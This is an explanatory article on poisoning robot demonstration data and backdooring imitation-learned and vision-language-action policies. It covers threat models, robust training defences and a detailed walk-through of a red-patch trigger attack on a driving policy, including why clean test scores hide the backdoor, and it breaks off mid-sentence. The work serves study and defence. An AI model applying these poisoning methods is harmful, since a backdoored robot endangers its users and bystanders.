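# Data poisoning of robot learning: how few corrupted demonstrations can degrade a learned policy

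## How robots learn from demonstrations and how the data can be poisoned

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change what a trained model does. In robotics the training data are mostly recordings of people performing tasks, and the model, called a policy, is the software that turns camera images into movements. Poisoning has long been studied in image classification and language modelling but is a fairly new subject for robots that learn from recordings. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) described their study, *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, as the first on policies learned purely from demonstrations. The stakes differ from those of a chatbot because a robot's wrong output is a movement, which nobody can filter out once the arm has made it.

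### Demonstrations and behaviour cloning

To teach a robot arm to put mugs on a shelf without programming the motion, a person might steer it through the task fifty times, from different starting positions, while a computer records. Each recording, called a demonstration or episode, is a sequence of observations (camera images, usually with the arm's joint angles), each paired with the action the person commanded at that moment. A policy is a function that maps an observation to an action. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations, uses supervised learning, the same method used to train software that labels photographs. The observation is the input, and the recorded action is the correct answer.

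In symbols, training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log πθ(aₜ | oₜ)

The sum runs over all N recorded pairs of an observation oₜ and an action aₜ, and πθ(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the policy also receives earlier observations and a written instruction. A pair adds about 0.11 to the sum if the policy assigns its recorded action a probability of 0.9. If that probability is 0.01, the pair adds about 4.6, as much as about 44 pairs of the first kind. Many current policies use a different loss, but the recorded action remains the target in all of them.

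The formula counts every action in the dataset as correct, whether or not the mug reached the shelf, so anyone who can add pairs to the dataset can choose some of the actions the policy is trained to copy. If the corrupted pairs share a distinctive feature, such as a red sticker in the corner of the image, a large neural network can fit them and still output its usual actions when that feature is absent.

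A policy does not always learn the poisoned behavior. *ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that two nearly identical images paired with contradictory actions pull the policy's parameters in opposing directions, and the clean majority can then outweigh the few poisoned examples. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment, and it varies a good deal with the attack.

### Compounding error

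Unlike a photo classifier's mistakes, a robot's mistakes change what it observes next. If the gripper closes a centimetre short of the mug, the camera shows a closed gripper beside a mug, and no demonstration contains that view because the demonstrators did not miss. The policy has to extrapolate, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the robot drifts further from anything in the recordings, a process called compounding error.

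The classical bound appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action in situations that the demonstrator visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, π the learned policy and π* the demonstrator, then

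J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. A mistake can spoil at most T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most T²ε.

A policy that errs once in a thousand steps would average 0.2 mistakes per run of a 200-step task if no mistake led to another. If the robot never recovers from its first mistake, about 18% of runs contain a mistake and the average run has about 19 bad steps, nearly a hundred times as many. The bound allows up to 40 bad steps. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises the bound to 160.

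Ross and colleagues note that the excess cost does grow quadratically in some problems. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the partly trained policy, has the expert label the situations it reaches with the correct actions, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. The excess cost then falls to roughly uTε, where u is the extra cost of a single wrong action when the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small. Without these corrections, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a matching lower bound and attributes the extra factor to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes.

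Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later showed that the shortfall can grow more slowly than quadratically with T. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss above, assuming that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Under these assumptions, the shortfall grows linearly with T when every step carries its own reward, and does not grow with T when the total reward of a run has a fixed maximum, as with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Quadratic growth returns if the policy has separate parameters for each step, and it can return if the demonstrator behaves randomly, as human demonstrators do to some extent.

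Robot arms raise a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A policy will practically never reproduce a demonstrator's joint angle exactly, as it can a discrete choice such as "brake", and the milder results depend on exact matches. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with task length when they trained policies for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem.

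In practice, action chunking partly remedies compounding error. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot executes some or all of it before looking again. According to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, virtually all leading robot policies now do this. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable without feedback. For systems without this stability, they proved that the same result comes from adding noise while the expert demonstrates, which puts small recoveries into the data. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces compounding error, though in their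 simulated tasks a policy that acted on a slightly old observation did about as well. While a chunk runs, however, the robot does not correct itself using new images.

Because errors compound, an attacker may not need to corrupt a whole task. Kalra and colleagues make this argument for driving, where a burst of acceleration that is harmless on a straight road can put the car somewhere no demonstration covers if it happens in a bend. The theorems do not establish how much of a task an attacker must corrupt, because they assume that every demonstration comes from the expert, and none of them relates the number of corrupted demonstrations to the size of ε.

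### Vision-language-action models

Until a few years ago, most learned policies handled one task each. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Li and colleagues describe the usual design as an image encoder, a language model that combines the image features with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into motor commands. Developers train the first two parts on web images and text, then train the policy on robot demonstrations, often in large numbers. OpenVLA, the model that most published attacks target, has seven billion parameters and learned from 970,000 episodes.

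SmolVLA is a much smaller example, with 450 million parameters. It takes several camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint state, and returns a chunk of 50 actions. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) pretrained the model on 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets that hobbyists and laboratories had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The pretraining raised average success on three real tasks from 51.7% to 78.3%. The team selected the datasets by robot type, number of episodes, general quality and frame coverage, and none of these criteria concerns who made the recordings or why.

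In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) observe that users usually fine-tune a pretrained VLA before deploying it, which means training it further on demonstrations from the place where the robot will work. They fine-tuned six models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household-style manipulation. It has four suites, each with ten tasks and between 379 and 454 demonstrations. On the suite that varies the layout of objects, five of the six models reached 97–99% success with all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, about five per task, the same five ranged from 31% to 94%. The best of them, π0.5, reached 75% with 25 demonstrations.

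Small fine-tuning sets are also normal on real robots, because each demonstration takes a person's time. Shukor and colleagues collected 50 per task, ten from each of five starting positions. *State Backdoor* (2026), an attack study, used 100 per task, and *FOCA* (2026) treats adaptation with 10 to 30 demonstrations as a realistic target. Better pretrained models will probably reduce these numbers further, which is good for users but also makes each recording a larger share of the fine-tuning data. One bad episode added to 50 good ones is about 2% of the dataset.

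### What the attacker controls and wants

Published attacks differ along four axes, and a success rate means little until the reader knows where on each of them the attack sits.

The attacker's access matters most. A data-only attacker can contribute or edit demonstrations, but somebody else trains the policy in the normal way. A training-control attacker also runs or alters the training, which gives them much more power. This is a realistic threat when a customer sends data to a fine-tuning service or downloads a finished model from a stranger. Chen and colleagues took BadVLA, an attack designed for someone who controls the training, and restricted it to poisoned data. On one LIBERO suite, it then produced the attacker's chosen behaviour in only 13.1% of cases, and the model's ordinary performance also collapsed. They adapted BadVLA themselves while presenting a rival method, so the figure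 may understate how well it can work. It is still plausible that an attack weakens when the attacker loses control of the training, and headline numbers can hide this. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only 1% poisoned data, but the attacker also trains the model, with one set of add-on parameters for clean examples and another for poisoned ones, which someone who only uploads recordings cannot do.

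Attacks also differ in whether they use a trigger. Poisoning without a trigger makes the policy worse in general, and the developer has a fair chance of noticing this in the first test runs. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a word in the instruction, a patch in the image or an object on the table. *State Backdoor* uses the robot's starting joint configuration. Without the trigger, the policy completes its proper task about as often as before. Backdoors get most of the attention because this frequency, called the clean success rate, is what a developer would normally check before deployment. However, the attacker must arrange for the trigger to appear at the right place and time, or wait for it to occur by chance.

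A third difference is what the attacker edits. The direct method changes the recorded actions. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, an experiment on a low-cost arm, Bühler and Schutera (2026) put a trigger word in the instruction and replaced every action in the episode with one fixed joint position. Clean-label poisoning alters the observations and leaves the recorded actions correct. Kalra and colleagues added a small coloured patch to images from a driving game, but only to images in which the demonstrator was already accelerating. The policy learns to associate the patch with acceleration, so at test time the patch can make it accelerate when it should brake. A reviewer who replays the recorded actions should notice an arm frozen in one position for a whole episode, but will find nothing wrong with the actions in a clean-label episode.

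Finally, attacks differ in their aim. Disruption makes the robot fail its task, while redirection makes it complete a different task that the attacker chose, such as picking up a cup when the instruction names a bowl. Huang and colleagues stress that redirection is much harder, since the robot must approach, grasp, carry and place the wrong object while responding to new images throughout. Compounding error makes disruption easier but redirection harder, because the policy must learn the substitute task from a handful of poisoned demonstrations and can drift off course while performing it.

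Disruption and redirection also call for different measures of success. Researchers usually measure disruption by how often the robot fails when the trigger is present, but a mediocre policy fails fairly often without any attack. They measure redirection by how often the robot completes the attacker's task, which hardly ever happens by accident. An 80% attack success rate is therefore a far stronger result for redirection than for disruption.

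### Poisoning compared with attacks on a finished policy

Poisoning differs from adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker tampers with the input of a trained policy rather than its training data, for instance by placing a specially computed pattern in front of the camera. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists adversarial inputs and backdoors as separate threats at nearly every stage from perception to movement, along with sensor jamming and spoofing.

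A backdoor attack resembles an adversarial attack because both involve something unusual in the input at run time, but they exploit weaknesses with different origins. An adversarial pattern exploits errors that remain after training on clean data, and the attacker typically needs the policy itself, or a similar one, to compute it. A backdoor trigger can be as simple as a plain red square, because the poisoned data trained the policy to respond to it. That response is stored in the policy's parameters, so every copy of the policy has it. Experimenters can distinguish the two effects by showing the trigger to a policy trained only on clean data. Any harm the trigger causes there is not due to poisoning, so they should subtract it when measuring the attack's effect.

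### Poisoning rate and poison count

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned demonstrations. The poisoning rate is their share of the training data:

rate = poisoned / (clean + poisoned)

Bühler and Schutera, for example, added three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 3/323, or about 0.9%. With a single poisoned episode, the rate is 1/321, or about 0.3%. The same three episodes would make up 5.7% of a fine-tuning set with 50 clean demonstrations, and about 0.013% of a pool the size of SmolVLA's pretraining data.

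Poisoning rates from different studies are comparable only if they share a denominator. Kalra and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images that carried one particular action, which came to 2.31% of their whole dataset. They counted single images, whereas most robotics papers count episodes. An average episode in SmolVLA's pretraining data has about 460 frames, so three poisoned demonstrations can contain well over a thousand poisoned training pairs. An attacker's effort depends mainly on the number of poisoned episodes, since someone has to record or edit each one. Only experiments on datasets of different sizes can show whether the attack's success depends on that number or on the poisoning rate.

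## Corrupted demonstrations without a trigger, and a training method that tolerates them

The simplest way to poison a robot's training data is to include wrong actions without a trigger, so that the policy performs worse every time it runs. Faulty recording equipment and tired demonstrators can produce similar data by accident, and much of the research covers accidents and attacks together.

### Why averaging is fragile

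Suppose that 20 demonstrations pass through the same situation, with the gripper directly above a mug, and that the demonstrator makes no sideways movement in any of them. A corrupted 21st demonstration records a sideways movement of 40 mm there. A policy trained with squared error, a common choice for continuous actions, outputs the movement a that minimises

20a² + (a − 40)²

The derivative, 42a − 80, is zero at a = 40/21, or about 1.9 mm. The policy now moves the gripper 1.9 mm to the side every time, a movement that appears in none of the 21 demonstrations.

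An error of 1.9 mm may not matter with a mug, but if the corrupted demonstration recorded 400 mm, the policy would move 19 mm. Without a cap on the size of recorded actions, an attacker could use a single bad value to shift the average by any amount. The median of the 21 values is zero in both cases, and it stays at zero as long as the good values outnumber the bad ones.

The error depends on the share of corrupted actions in that situation. Ten bad values among 200 good ones give the same 1.9 mm error as one among 20. An attacker who corrupts actions only where the gripper is above the mug can therefore reach a high share there while altering very little of the dataset. However, a neural network also learns from similar situations, and clean data from those may bring its output closer to the correct action.

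Many newer policies do not output an average. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, and *CARF* (2026) describes how this lets it represent several different actions for the same image. A diffusion policy that fitted the 21 demonstrations perfectly would usually keep the gripper still, but about once in 21 attempts it would move the full 40 mm. If it faced this choice ten times in a run, about 39% of runs would contain at least one such movement. The policy would make an occasional large error instead of a constant small one, and compounding error can turn that large error into a failed task.

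### What corruption does to ordinary behaviour cloning

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, measured the damage on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The dataset held 60,000 state-action pairs from a policy that had mastered the task through reinforcement learning. They replaced the actions in up to 20% of the pairs, chosen at random, and left the states unchanged. In one version the new actions were the extreme values −1 or +1, and in the other they were random numbers between these limits.

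The reward of ordinary behaviour cloning fell drastically as the share of corrupted demonstrations rose. With the team's proposed method, Robust Behavior Cloning, the reward barely changed up to 20% corruption and nearly matched that of a policy trained on clean data. Results were similar on three other simulated walking robots.

With 15% of the pairs corrupted, ordinary behaviour cloning stayed well below the expert even as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Averaging explains at least part of this. If −1 and +1 are equally likely, the corrupted actions average zero, so a policy trained on unlimited data with squared error would output 85% of the correct action in every state. Adding more data with the same share of corruption only brings the policy closer to that weakened action.

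These are large amounts of corruption. Twenty per cent of 60,000 pairs is 12,000, or about 26 of 130 episodes if each is as long as the average episode in SmolVLA's pretraining data. But the replacement actions were random, and a deliberate attacker could shift the average action further by making them all push the robot in the same direction.

### Training on the median batch

Robust Behavior Cloning replaces the average with a median. If ε is the share of pairs that may be corrupted, each training step works as follows:

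1. Shuffle all the pairs and split them into batches of at most 1/(3ε) pairs.
2. Compute the average loss on every batch.
3. Find the batch whose loss is the median.
4. Update the policy with the gradient from that batch only.

The full algorithm trains two policies at once, π and a rival π′, and ranks the batches by the difference between their losses:

π̂ = arg min over π of max over π′ of medianⱼ ( ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) )

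Here ℓⱼ is the average loss on batch j. Each step adjusts π to lower the median difference and π′ to raise it. Taking the difference removes much of the variation caused by some batches being harder than others for any policy.

The median is safe because corruption can reach only a minority of the batches. With ε = 10%, the limit on batch size is 3.3, so 60,000 pairs are split into 20,000 batches of three. Each of the 6,000 corrupted pairs is in exactly one batch, so at most 6,000 batches, or 30%, contain any corruption. If these batches have the highest losses, they take the last 6,000 places in the ranking, and the median batch, at about place 10,000, is clean.

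An attacker might instead choose wrong actions that produce an unremarkable loss, so that a corrupted batch has the median loss. About 10,000 batches then have a lower loss and about 10,000 have a higher one. At most 6,000 of all the batches are corrupted, so each group includes at least about 4,000 clean batches. The corrupted batch can supply the gradient, but only if its loss is within the range of ordinary clean batches.

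The batches have to be this small because with 32 pairs per batch, a common size in machine learning, about 97% would contain at least one corrupted pair and the median would offer no protection.

The method requires the developer to estimate ε in advance, and it evaluates the whole dataset before every update. On Hopper it took 368 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's performance, compared with 88 seconds for ordinary behaviour cloning on clean data. On the other three robots it took between 2.4 and 3.4 times as long as ordinary cloning. Those policies were small networks that received about 30 numbers describing the robot's state. Evaluating a seven-billion-parameter model such as OpenVLA on all its training images before each update would take far too much computation, though a developer could apply the same idea to a random sample of the data.

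### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues also give a theorem, numbered 4.1 in their paper. An adversary may replace a share ε of the N pairs with anything at all. The learner chooses from a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's policy π_E, and uses batches of at most 1/(3ε) pairs. Then, with probability at least 1 − c₁δ for some constant c₁,

E over s ~ ρ_E of ‖π̂(·|s) − π_E(·|s)‖²_TV = O( log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ )

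The left side measures how far the learned policy is from the expert's. The total variation distance, marked TV, is 0 if two policies choose their actions with identical probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. The theorem squares this distance and averages it over ρ_E, the distribution of states that the expert visits. On the right, the logarithmic term is the same as for behaviour cloning on clean data and shrinks as N grows. The term τ is the value of the median objective when training ends. A companion theorem converts the distance into lost reward, with the usual quadratic dependence on task length.

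The paper states the condition ε < 0.5, but a batch must contain at least one pair, so the limit on batch size requires ε to be at most one third. Assuming a finite set of policies is a standard simplification.

The bound is too strong if taken literally. Suppose the gripper is above the mug in 10% of the pairs, and all of these record a movement to the left. The expert may have moved left, or the expert may have moved right and an attacker with a budget of 10% changed every one of those actions. Both cases produce the same dataset, so no training method can determine which action is correct, however large N is.

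Let Π contain only the two policies that differ in this situation. Whichever one the algorithm selects is wrong under one of the histories, and under that history the left side of the bound is 0.1. However, τ is zero, because about 73% of batches of three contain no pair from above the mug, and the two policies have equal losses on those batches, so the median difference in loss is zero. The right side therefore shrinks towards zero as N grows, while the error stays at 0.1.

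Discussing the theorem, Liu and colleagues describe τ as including a part proportional to ε. A bound with a separate term of that size would be consistent with the example. It would still be useful, since under squared error a single corrupted pair can do unlimited harm, but it would allow a policy that is always wrong in one uncommon situation. An attacker could aim for that outcome. The method could also lose correct but rare behaviour, such as recovering from a slipped grasp, because batches that contain it have unusual losses and the method seldom uses them for the gradient.

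The theorem does not cover backdoors. Its average includes only states that the expert visits, and an attacker normally chooses a trigger that does not occur in ordinary work. States with the trigger then have zero weight, so the policy could do anything in them without affecting the bound. This would apply, for example, to the coloured patch that Kalra and colleagues used against a driving policy.

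Median training might still weaken some backdoors. When a poisoned pair combines a trigger with a badly wrong action, its loss starts high, so its batch is unlikely to have the median loss. Clean-label poisoning would probably be harder to suppress, because the recorded actions are correct and may not produce a high loss. Liu and colleagues did not test median training against either kind of attack.

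### Mistakes that the demonstrator actually makes

On Hopper, only the recorded actions were wrong. The demonstrator had hopped correctly, so the recorded states were still those of a good run. A real mistake also changes the states that follow it. If a person knocks the mug over, the rest of the demonstration takes place on a table with a fallen mug.

In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed a demonstrator who takes a wrong action with probability η at every step and continues from the resulting state. The learner's goal is to perform as well as the demonstrator would without mistakes. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^H, where H is the number of steps, even if the learner knows how often the mistakes occur and what they look like. For a task with 200 steps, this factor is about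 7.5 if η is 1% and about 28,500 if η is 5%.

(1 − η)^H is the probability that a demonstration contains no mistake. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the robot permanently off course, so only flawless demonstrations show what to do near the end of the task. When η is 5%, only one 200-step demonstration in 28,500 is flawless. The amount of data required grows much more slowly if the learner can run its own policy and query the same imperfect demonstrator for the correct action in each state it reaches, as in DAgger.

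The total share of wrong actions is therefore a poor measure of harm. If 5% of actions are wrong, all in the same 5% of episodes, the other 95% of episodes are intact and the exponential penalty does not arise. An attacker who contributes a few bad episodes leaves the learner far more usable data than a demonstrator who makes occasional uncorrected mistakes in every episode.

### Using a trusted set of demonstrations

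Median training needs no clean data, only an estimate of ε. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, assumed instead that the developer has some verified demonstrations, recorded for instance while engineers supervised the machine. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these from the main dataset. For each episode in the main dataset it outputs a number d between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the episode resembles the verified ones. The episode's weight in training is

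w = d / (1 − d), limited to the range 0.001 to 2

An episode with d = 0.5 counts once, and one with d = 0.05 counts about a twentieth as much. The verified demonstrations only determine the weights, and the policy does not train on them.

With a perfect discriminator and no limits on the weights, training on the weighted data would be the same as training on clean data. If α is the contaminated share and bad episodes never resemble good ones, the correct weight for a clean episode is 1/(1 − α), which is 1.25 at 20% contamination and 5 at 80%. Pandian and Baheri describe their error bound as independent of the contamination rate, but they cap the weights at 2, so this holds only up to α = 50%. The bound also includes a term for the discriminator's mistakes.

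They tested the method on four simulated walking robots and contaminated between 20% and 100% of the episodes. The method kept more than 80% of its clean performance at up to 60% contamination, while ordinary behaviour cloning kept roughly half at 60%. Their results at 100% are hard to believe. With noise added to the actions in every HalfCheetah episode, they report a score above 10,000, against about 2,500 for ordinary behaviour cloning. Reweighting cannot supply clean actions when the dataset contains none, so something else probably contributed to that gap.

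The verified set was 20% of the expert episodes. For a fine-tuning set of 50 demonstrations, a similar proportion would be about ten carefully checked demonstrations, which seems feasible. It is less clear that the checking would be worthwhile against only a few bad episodes. Pandian and Baheri tested no contamination level below 20%, and when contamination was low and affected only the states, their method did 3–7% worse than the best alternative on two of the robots.

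### Malicious demonstrations that resemble good ones

A discriminator can only reduce the weight of episodes that look different from the verified ones, so an attacker would try to make the corrupted episodes look similar. Alipanah (2025) examined how much harm is possible under such a constraint in a University of Waterloo thesis, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*. The learner uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means it infers from the demonstrations a reward function that represents the outcomes the demonstrator values, then trains a policy to maximise that reward.

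In CliffWorld, a small grid, the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. Alipanah gave the attacker full knowledge of the grid and the true reward, and computed malicious demonstrations that earn as little as possible while visiting each kind of state about as often as the expert does, within a set tolerance. When 10% of the 1,000 demonstrations were malicious, the learned policy lost about as much reward as when 50% were random ones held to the same tolerance. Alipanah and Pant (2025) report in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* that the policy lost about 10 units of reward per run when 10% of the demonstrations were malicious.

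This form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the agent would visit each kind of state as often as the demonstrators did on average. If it succeeds exactly, the value of the learned policy is

V = (1 − δ)V_E + δV_A

where δ is the malicious share, and V_E and V_A are the average rewards of the expert's and the attacker's demonstrations. This is the calculation with the mug and the gripper again, with whole demonstrations in place of sideways movements.

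By this formula, a loss of 10 units at δ = 10% means that the malicious demonstrations score about 100 units lower than the expert's. A CliffWorld run lasts ten steps, each of which loses 1 unit plus another 10 if it lands on the cliff, so the worst possible score is about −110. The malicious demonstrations must therefore step onto the cliff repeatedly, which a person watching them would probably notice. Alipanah and Pant also report that the attack did much less damage with a tight tolerance, even at high malicious shares. It also did less damage in Four Rooms, a larger grid with longer runs and smaller penalties. The 10% figure comes from an all-knowing attacker with a loose tolerance in a very small world, and it applies to a learning method other than behaviour cloning.

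### Tests on real robots

Experiments on physical arms are more recent and mostly concern accidental errors. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, trained a diffusion policy to make a Franka arm pick up a piece of broccoli, put it in a drawer and close the drawer. They recorded 40 good demonstrations and 20 in which two of the researchers imitated errors typical of beginners. Adding the flawed demonstrations reduced success at picking up the broccoli from 45% to 20%. Success on the full task was 15% either way. Each policy was tested 20 times, so the fall in successful pickups, from nine to four, could be due to chance.

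Their filter, GiB, splits each demonstration into subtasks and removes the subtasks that deviate most from the majority. It raised success on the full task to 70%, compared with 15% from the good demonstrations alone. Sojib and colleagues attribute this to keeping the good parts of flawed demonstrations. However, a simpler filter that discards whole demonstrations reached 45%, so either some flawed demonstrations were useful as a whole or the results vary considerably between runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that ranking demonstrations by their influence on the policy's success gave better policies than choosing those that looked best, so apparent quality can mislead. GiB also relies on most demonstrations being good, and its user must decide how many subtasks to remove.

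A demonstration can also pair a competent movement with the wrong instruction. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) gave 30% of the demonstrations in two real-robot datasets a randomly chosen wrong instruction. Their audit compares each episode with similar ones and flags it if its instruction does not fit. In the larger dataset of 2,980 demonstrations, the audit found the right instruction for 97.9% of the mislabelled demonstrations it caught. Correcting the instruction instead of discarding the episode keeps the movement in the dataset. Auditing the data could improve a π0.5 policy on a real robot, though they ran each policy only ten times per task. They found that auditing helps most when the policy needs the instruction to tell which task to do. Where the scene leaves only one sensible task, a policy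 can do well without using the instruction.

*Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) describes a way to protect published demonstrations so that others can evaluate existing policies on them but cannot train new ones. The publisher adds faint noise to every image and leaves the actions correct. On a real two-armed robot, π0 trained on the altered recordings failed every trial of two tasks, compared with success rates of 90% and 60% after training on the clean recordings.

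The noise works because it is correlated with the recorded action. During training, the policy learns to infer the action from the noise, which is easier than inferring it from the scene, but the noise is missing in the real world. In a simulated test, SmolVLA succeeded in 74.2% of runs when trained on clean images and 73.8% when trained on images with random noise, while action-correlated noise of the same maximum strength reduced success to zero. Robust Behavior Cloning could not be expected to help, since every batch is altered and the policy fits the altered data very well. Because the publisher controls the entire dataset, the result does not show what an attacker could achieve by altering the images in only a few episodes.

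## A simulated driving policy with a hidden visual trigger

Kalra and colleagues altered nine pixels in about 2% of the images and left every recorded action unchanged. The resulting policy drove normally until those nine pixels turned red, then nearly always accelerated. By comparison, the publisher who protected a dataset with noise had to alter every image.

### The driving game and the poisoned frames

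Their experiments use Car Racing, a simple video game in which the policy receives a 96 × 96 pixel colour image of the track from above. At every step it picks one of five actions: accelerate ("gas"), brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. According to the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* page, the simulator divides 1,000 points equally among the track's tiles, awards a tile's points when the car first reaches it, and deducts 0.1 points per step. A car that finishes in 732 steps scores 926.8. Driving far off the track costs 100 points and ends the run, and no run lasts more than 1,000 steps.

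The demonstrator was a program that had learned the game through reinforcement learning. Kalra and colleagues painted a solid red square, three pixels wide, in the top left corner of some of the frames in which the program had chosen gas. They then trained a small neural network on the whole dataset with ordinary behaviour cloning. This is a data-only attack, although the attacker can edit any frame in the dataset. At test time, the attacker inserts the same square into the image the policy receives.

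### How correct actions teach a false rule

In the poisoned dataset, every image with a red square is paired with the gas action. No image shows the square in a bend where the demonstrator braked or steered, so a policy that accelerates whenever it sees the square fits the training data perfectly, even though the square is not a valid reason to accelerate.

Learning the rule also lowers the training loss. Suppose that on a certain stretch of road the demonstrator sometimes accelerated and sometimes coasted, and that the policy gives gas a probability of 0.6 there. Each gas frame then adds 0.51 to the loss. If the policy raises the probability to 0.99 on frames with a red square, each of those frames adds only 0.01. This doesn't increase the loss on other frames, because the square never appears when the demonstrator coasted.

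This works only if the rest of the image leaves some doubt about the action. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried the same approach on photographs of birds, frogs and other subjects, adding a corner pattern only to correctly labelled pictures. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class, because a network that can already recognise a bird gains little from the pattern. The network relied on the pattern only after the researchers distorted the photographs to make them harder to recognise. Driving frames are probably ambiguous enough without distortion, because similar views of the road can precede either gas or coasting. Kalra and colleagues suggest something similar, that the patch determines the action when the policy would otherwise be uncertain, but they did not test it.

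An attacker can create such a false rule without editing any files. In *Bait and Switch* (2020), Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a town where electronic billboards beside the traffic lights showed a dog at green, a cat at red and a fish at yellow. Honest annotators labelled the lights correctly, and a classifier trained on the pictures learned to use the billboards as evidence. When the attacker swapped the animals, accuracy fell from 98% to 77% with billboards at three of the 37 lights, and to 34% with billboards at all of them. A classifier trained without the billboards was still 98% accurate when they appeared, so the loss came from the poisoned training.

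Because the actions and labels are correct, checking them would not expose either attack. Wrong labels are easier to find. Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled pictures among 50,000 and ranked them all by the loss of a classifier trained on a small clean set. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones. A patched gas frame would not stand out by its loss, because gas is a reasonable prediction for it. A reviewer has to look at the images, where a bright red square is fairly conspicuous. Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that this visibility limits the square's use as a trigger.

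### How much control the trigger gives

With 5% of the gas frames (2.31% of the dataset) poisoned, the policy chose gas almost every time the red square appeared. Poisoning a larger share made little difference. The team also tried a patch of random noise, generated once and reused in every poisoned frame. Each row of the table below averages ten training runs, and the second and third rows have 5% of gas frames poisoned. The ± figures are standard errors.

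| Training data | Mean score without the trigger | Gas chosen when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 841.3 ± 1.7 | 31% |
| Red patch | 839.0 ± 1.3 | 96% |
| Noise patch | 836.6 ± 1.8 | 80% |

The unpoisoned policy accelerated in 31% of frames because gas is often the right action anyway. If the poisoned policies also accelerated in all of those frames, the red patch changed about 95% of the remaining decisions and the noise patch about 72%. Subtler triggers needed more poison. The noise patch and a third version that only brightened the corner reached near-total control when they appeared in 20–25% of gas frames, or roughly 9–12% of the dataset. Trigger size mattered much less, and squares wider than five pixels gave no further gain.

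These figures count frames, not episodes. Gas frames make up about 46% of the dataset (2.31% divided by 5%). Patching all the gas frames in 5% of the episodes, or five demonstrations out of 100, would poison the same number of frames. Kalra and colleagues did not test whether poison concentrated in a few episodes works as well. They also describe no poisoning level between zero and 5%, so the smallest effective amount may be lower.

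### Why ordinary test scores miss the backdoor

Without the trigger, the red-patch policy scored 2.3 points (0.3%) lower than the unpoisoned one, a difference that could easily be due to chance and is too small for a developer to notice. In a later experiment, a red-patch policy's scores varied so much between runs that an average over ten runs would have a standard error of about 40 points.

More test runs would not reveal the backdoor, because the score measures driving on ordinary images, which the policy handles well. Checking the policy's predictions on held-out data from the same dataset fails too. That data also contains patched frames, all of them gas frames, and the backdoored policy predicts their actions correctly, so it may even look slightly more accurate than a clean policy.

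The attack noticeably lowers the ordinary score only at high poisoning rates. The score stayed near its baseline until 70–80% of gas frames were poisoned, then dropped sharply and collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but a simpler explanation is that at 100%, the dataset contains no example of acceleration without a red square. A policy that learned this faithfully would never accelerate in a normal test, and because the car starts at rest, it would not move. At 80%, gas accounts for only about 15% of the frames without the square, which may already be too little to drive well.

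### When the attacker shows the trigger

To test how much timing matters, Kalra and colleagues limited the attacker to 100 triggered steps per run and compared two ways of using them. One was to pick the steps at random. The other used the entropy of the policy's output,

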